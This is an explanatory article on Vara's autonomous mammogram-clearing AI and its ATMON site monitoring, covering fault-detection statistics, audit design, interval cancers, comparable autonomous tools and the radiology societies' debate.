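Vara credits the certificate to its monitoring system, ATMON, as much as to the AI model. ATMON sets each site's operating point, which determines which examinations the AI may clear. It also tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, and the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside its limits, ATMON can automatically stop autonomous reporting at that site and send the examinations back to radiologists, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026).

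Two findings support monitoring each site separately. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites, they found that the data had shifted and had to recalibrate the AI's threshold. In St. Gallen, another algorithm gave cancers much lower scores on one make of machine than on another. An autonomous system with the same weakness could start reporting cancers as normal as soon as a clinic installed a new machine.

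In its announcements, Vara does not give the limits or say how quickly each signal would cross them. It also does not explain what happens to women whose mammograms the AI cleared between the start of a fault and the alarm. A cautious programme would have radiologists reread those mammograms.

### What the monitoring can detect

How quickly a fault can be detected depends on how common its signal is. The typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month, or roughly 100 per working day. If a new machine raised the share of cleared examinations from 57% to 65%, chance alone could explain 65 clearances in one day. After a week, however, the site would have cleared about 325 of 500 women instead of 285, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so ATMON could detect this kind of fault quickly.

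A drop in the cancer detection rate takes much longer to show. At PRAIM's overall rate of 6.2 per 1,000, the site would find about 150 cancers a year. If the AI began clearing one in ten of them, the count would fall to about 135, but it could easily vary by more than 15 from year to year anyway. The site would need almost three years to notice the difference with reasonable confidence. Vara could detect the same fault within weeks if it affected every site, because its software processes more than 250,000 screenings a month. Pooling data across sites would not help much if only one site had the fault.

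Neither signal directly measures how many cancers the AI has cleared. For that, somebody has to find out what happened to the women. If *p* is the chance that a cleared examination hides a cancer, the chance of finding no cancers in *n* examinations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make this only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a programme follows up 6,000 cleared examinations and finds no missed cancers, the upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 3 in 6,000, or 1 in 2,000. In a programme that cleared a million examinations a year, that would allow for up to about 500 missed cancers annually. It is also a much weaker result than PRAIM's one in 5,800. At PRAIM's rate, 6,000 cleared examinations would contain about one missed cancer on average, and there would be a 36% chance of finding none.

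A single missed cancer among the 6,000 would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 1,260. The calculation also assumes that follow-up finds every cancer. If radiologists follow up by rereading the images, and they recognise 70% of the cancers, finding none in 6,000 gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,400.

Detecting a change in the miss rate takes even more data. To tell whether the rate had doubled from one in 5,800, a programme would need to follow up about 50,000 cleared examinations. It could expect 17 missed cancers among them if the rate had doubled, instead of eight or nine. A typical site would take more than three and a half years to clear that many examinations.

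### Waiting for missed cancers to appear

Counting the cancers an AI model missed can take years. A woman with a missed cancer may notice a lump months later, or the cancer may appear at her next screening after two years. The programme then has to wait for the cancer registry's data and match it to the screening records. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM's 20 months. At that pace, it would have replaced the model several times before anyone knew how many cancers the original had missed.

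An interval cancer also does not prove that the AI made a mistake. In a review of 46 interval cancers (*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*), radiologists judged that 17% had been missed at screening, 41% had not been visible, and the rest had shown only minimal signs. A programme that uses interval cancers as feedback therefore needs someone to re-examine the earlier images.

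The next screening round may not show whether the AI was right either. In PRAIM, the developer had used later screenings to confirm that examinations labelled "normal" in its training data were normal. This works if radiologists read the later mammogram. If the AI clears the same slow-growing cancer twice, its second mistake will appear to confirm the first. A developer who used such labels would train the next version on the AI's mistakes, even though no doctor had accepted a wrong result.

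A programme can get feedback on cleared examinations sooner by sending a random sample to two radiologists before the women get their results. The sample should be mixed in with ordinary cases so that the radiologists do not know what the AI decided.

At a single site, such an audit would reveal only a gross failure. If radiologists read 10% of the cleared examinations, they would read about 1,400 a year and, at PRAIM's rate, find one cancer every four years. A national audit would be far more useful. Ten percent of a million cleared examinations is 100,000, which would contain about 17 detectable cancers at PRAIM's rate and 34 if the rate had doubled. At PRAIM's average reading times, having two readers check each examination would take between 2,200 and 3,700 hours in total. That is about a year's work for two radiologists, a small workload for a national programme.

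### ChestLink and LumineticsCore

Before Vara, another company had already removed the doctor from an imaging result with LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), a test for diabetic eye disease that the FDA authorised in 2018. A clinic assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye doctor or recommends another test in 12 months. Its main trial, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, tested the software on 900 people with diabetes in primary care and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%.

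LumineticsCore therefore missed about one in eight patients with the disease. That risk is easier to accept than in breast screening, because many people with diabetes never get the eye examination they need. For them the alternative to LumineticsCore is no examination, whereas Vara's software would replace two specialists in Germany.

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit and certified in Europe in 2022, is a closer comparison. It reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds no abnormality. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including all but one of the 617 with critical findings. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so autonomous reporting would have saved radiologists less than a tenth of their work.

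The ten errors were among 130 cleared X-rays, a rate of one in 13, although nine of them were not critical. The rate is much higher than Vara's mainly because 72% of these hospital patients had an abnormal X-ray, while fewer than 1% of the women in PRAIM had breast cancer. An autonomous product with the same sensitivity in both settings can therefore be fairly safe in screening and much less safe in a hospital, which is a good reason to limit Vara's certificate to screening.

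### The dispute over autonomous reporting

In June 2020, the American College of Radiology and the RSNA wrote to the FDA that autonomous AI in radiology was premature. They doubted that the agency could assure the safety and effectiveness of such AI without more rigorous testing, surveillance and other oversight. They worried that algorithms often perform worse outside the hospitals where developers had trained and tested them, and wanted radiologists to gain experience with supervised AI first.

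Both societies later became more open to autonomous AI. In 2024, they joined radiologists' organisations from Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand in a statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. It accepts that some tools might one day work autonomously, and discusses how to monitor AI in use and judge whether a tool is suitable to work alone. US law would still rule this out for mammograms, because it requires a physician to interpret each one.

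Vara has answered some of the objections from 2020. PRAIM covered 12 sites, 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, and Vara says it has monitored every clinical case since 2019. Vara has only partly met the demand for surveillance. ATMON can detect a shift in the AI's scores within days, but the announcements describe no audit of cleared mammograms. Without one, nobody will know for years how many cancers the AI has missed.

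The best argument for autonomous reporting is the shortage of radiologists. Programmes are inviting more age groups, and Yao and Chae point out that double reading doubles the work on examinations that are nearly all negative. At PRAIM's average reading times, two radiologists would have spent about 170 hours on tagged examinations for each cancer they found there, compared with less than two and a half hours per cancer in the other examinations. If a shortage delays the reading of suspicious mammograms, spending those 170 hours on the suspicious mammograms instead may be better for women.

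But ATMON's main safeguard depends on the same radiologists. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. If the AI cleared 57 of the women and one radiologist read each of the rest, the site would need only 43 readings. A site that had cut its staff to match would have more than four times as much reading to do from the day ATMON switched autonomous reporting off. Unless other sites had agreed to take on the extra work, women would have to wait for their results.
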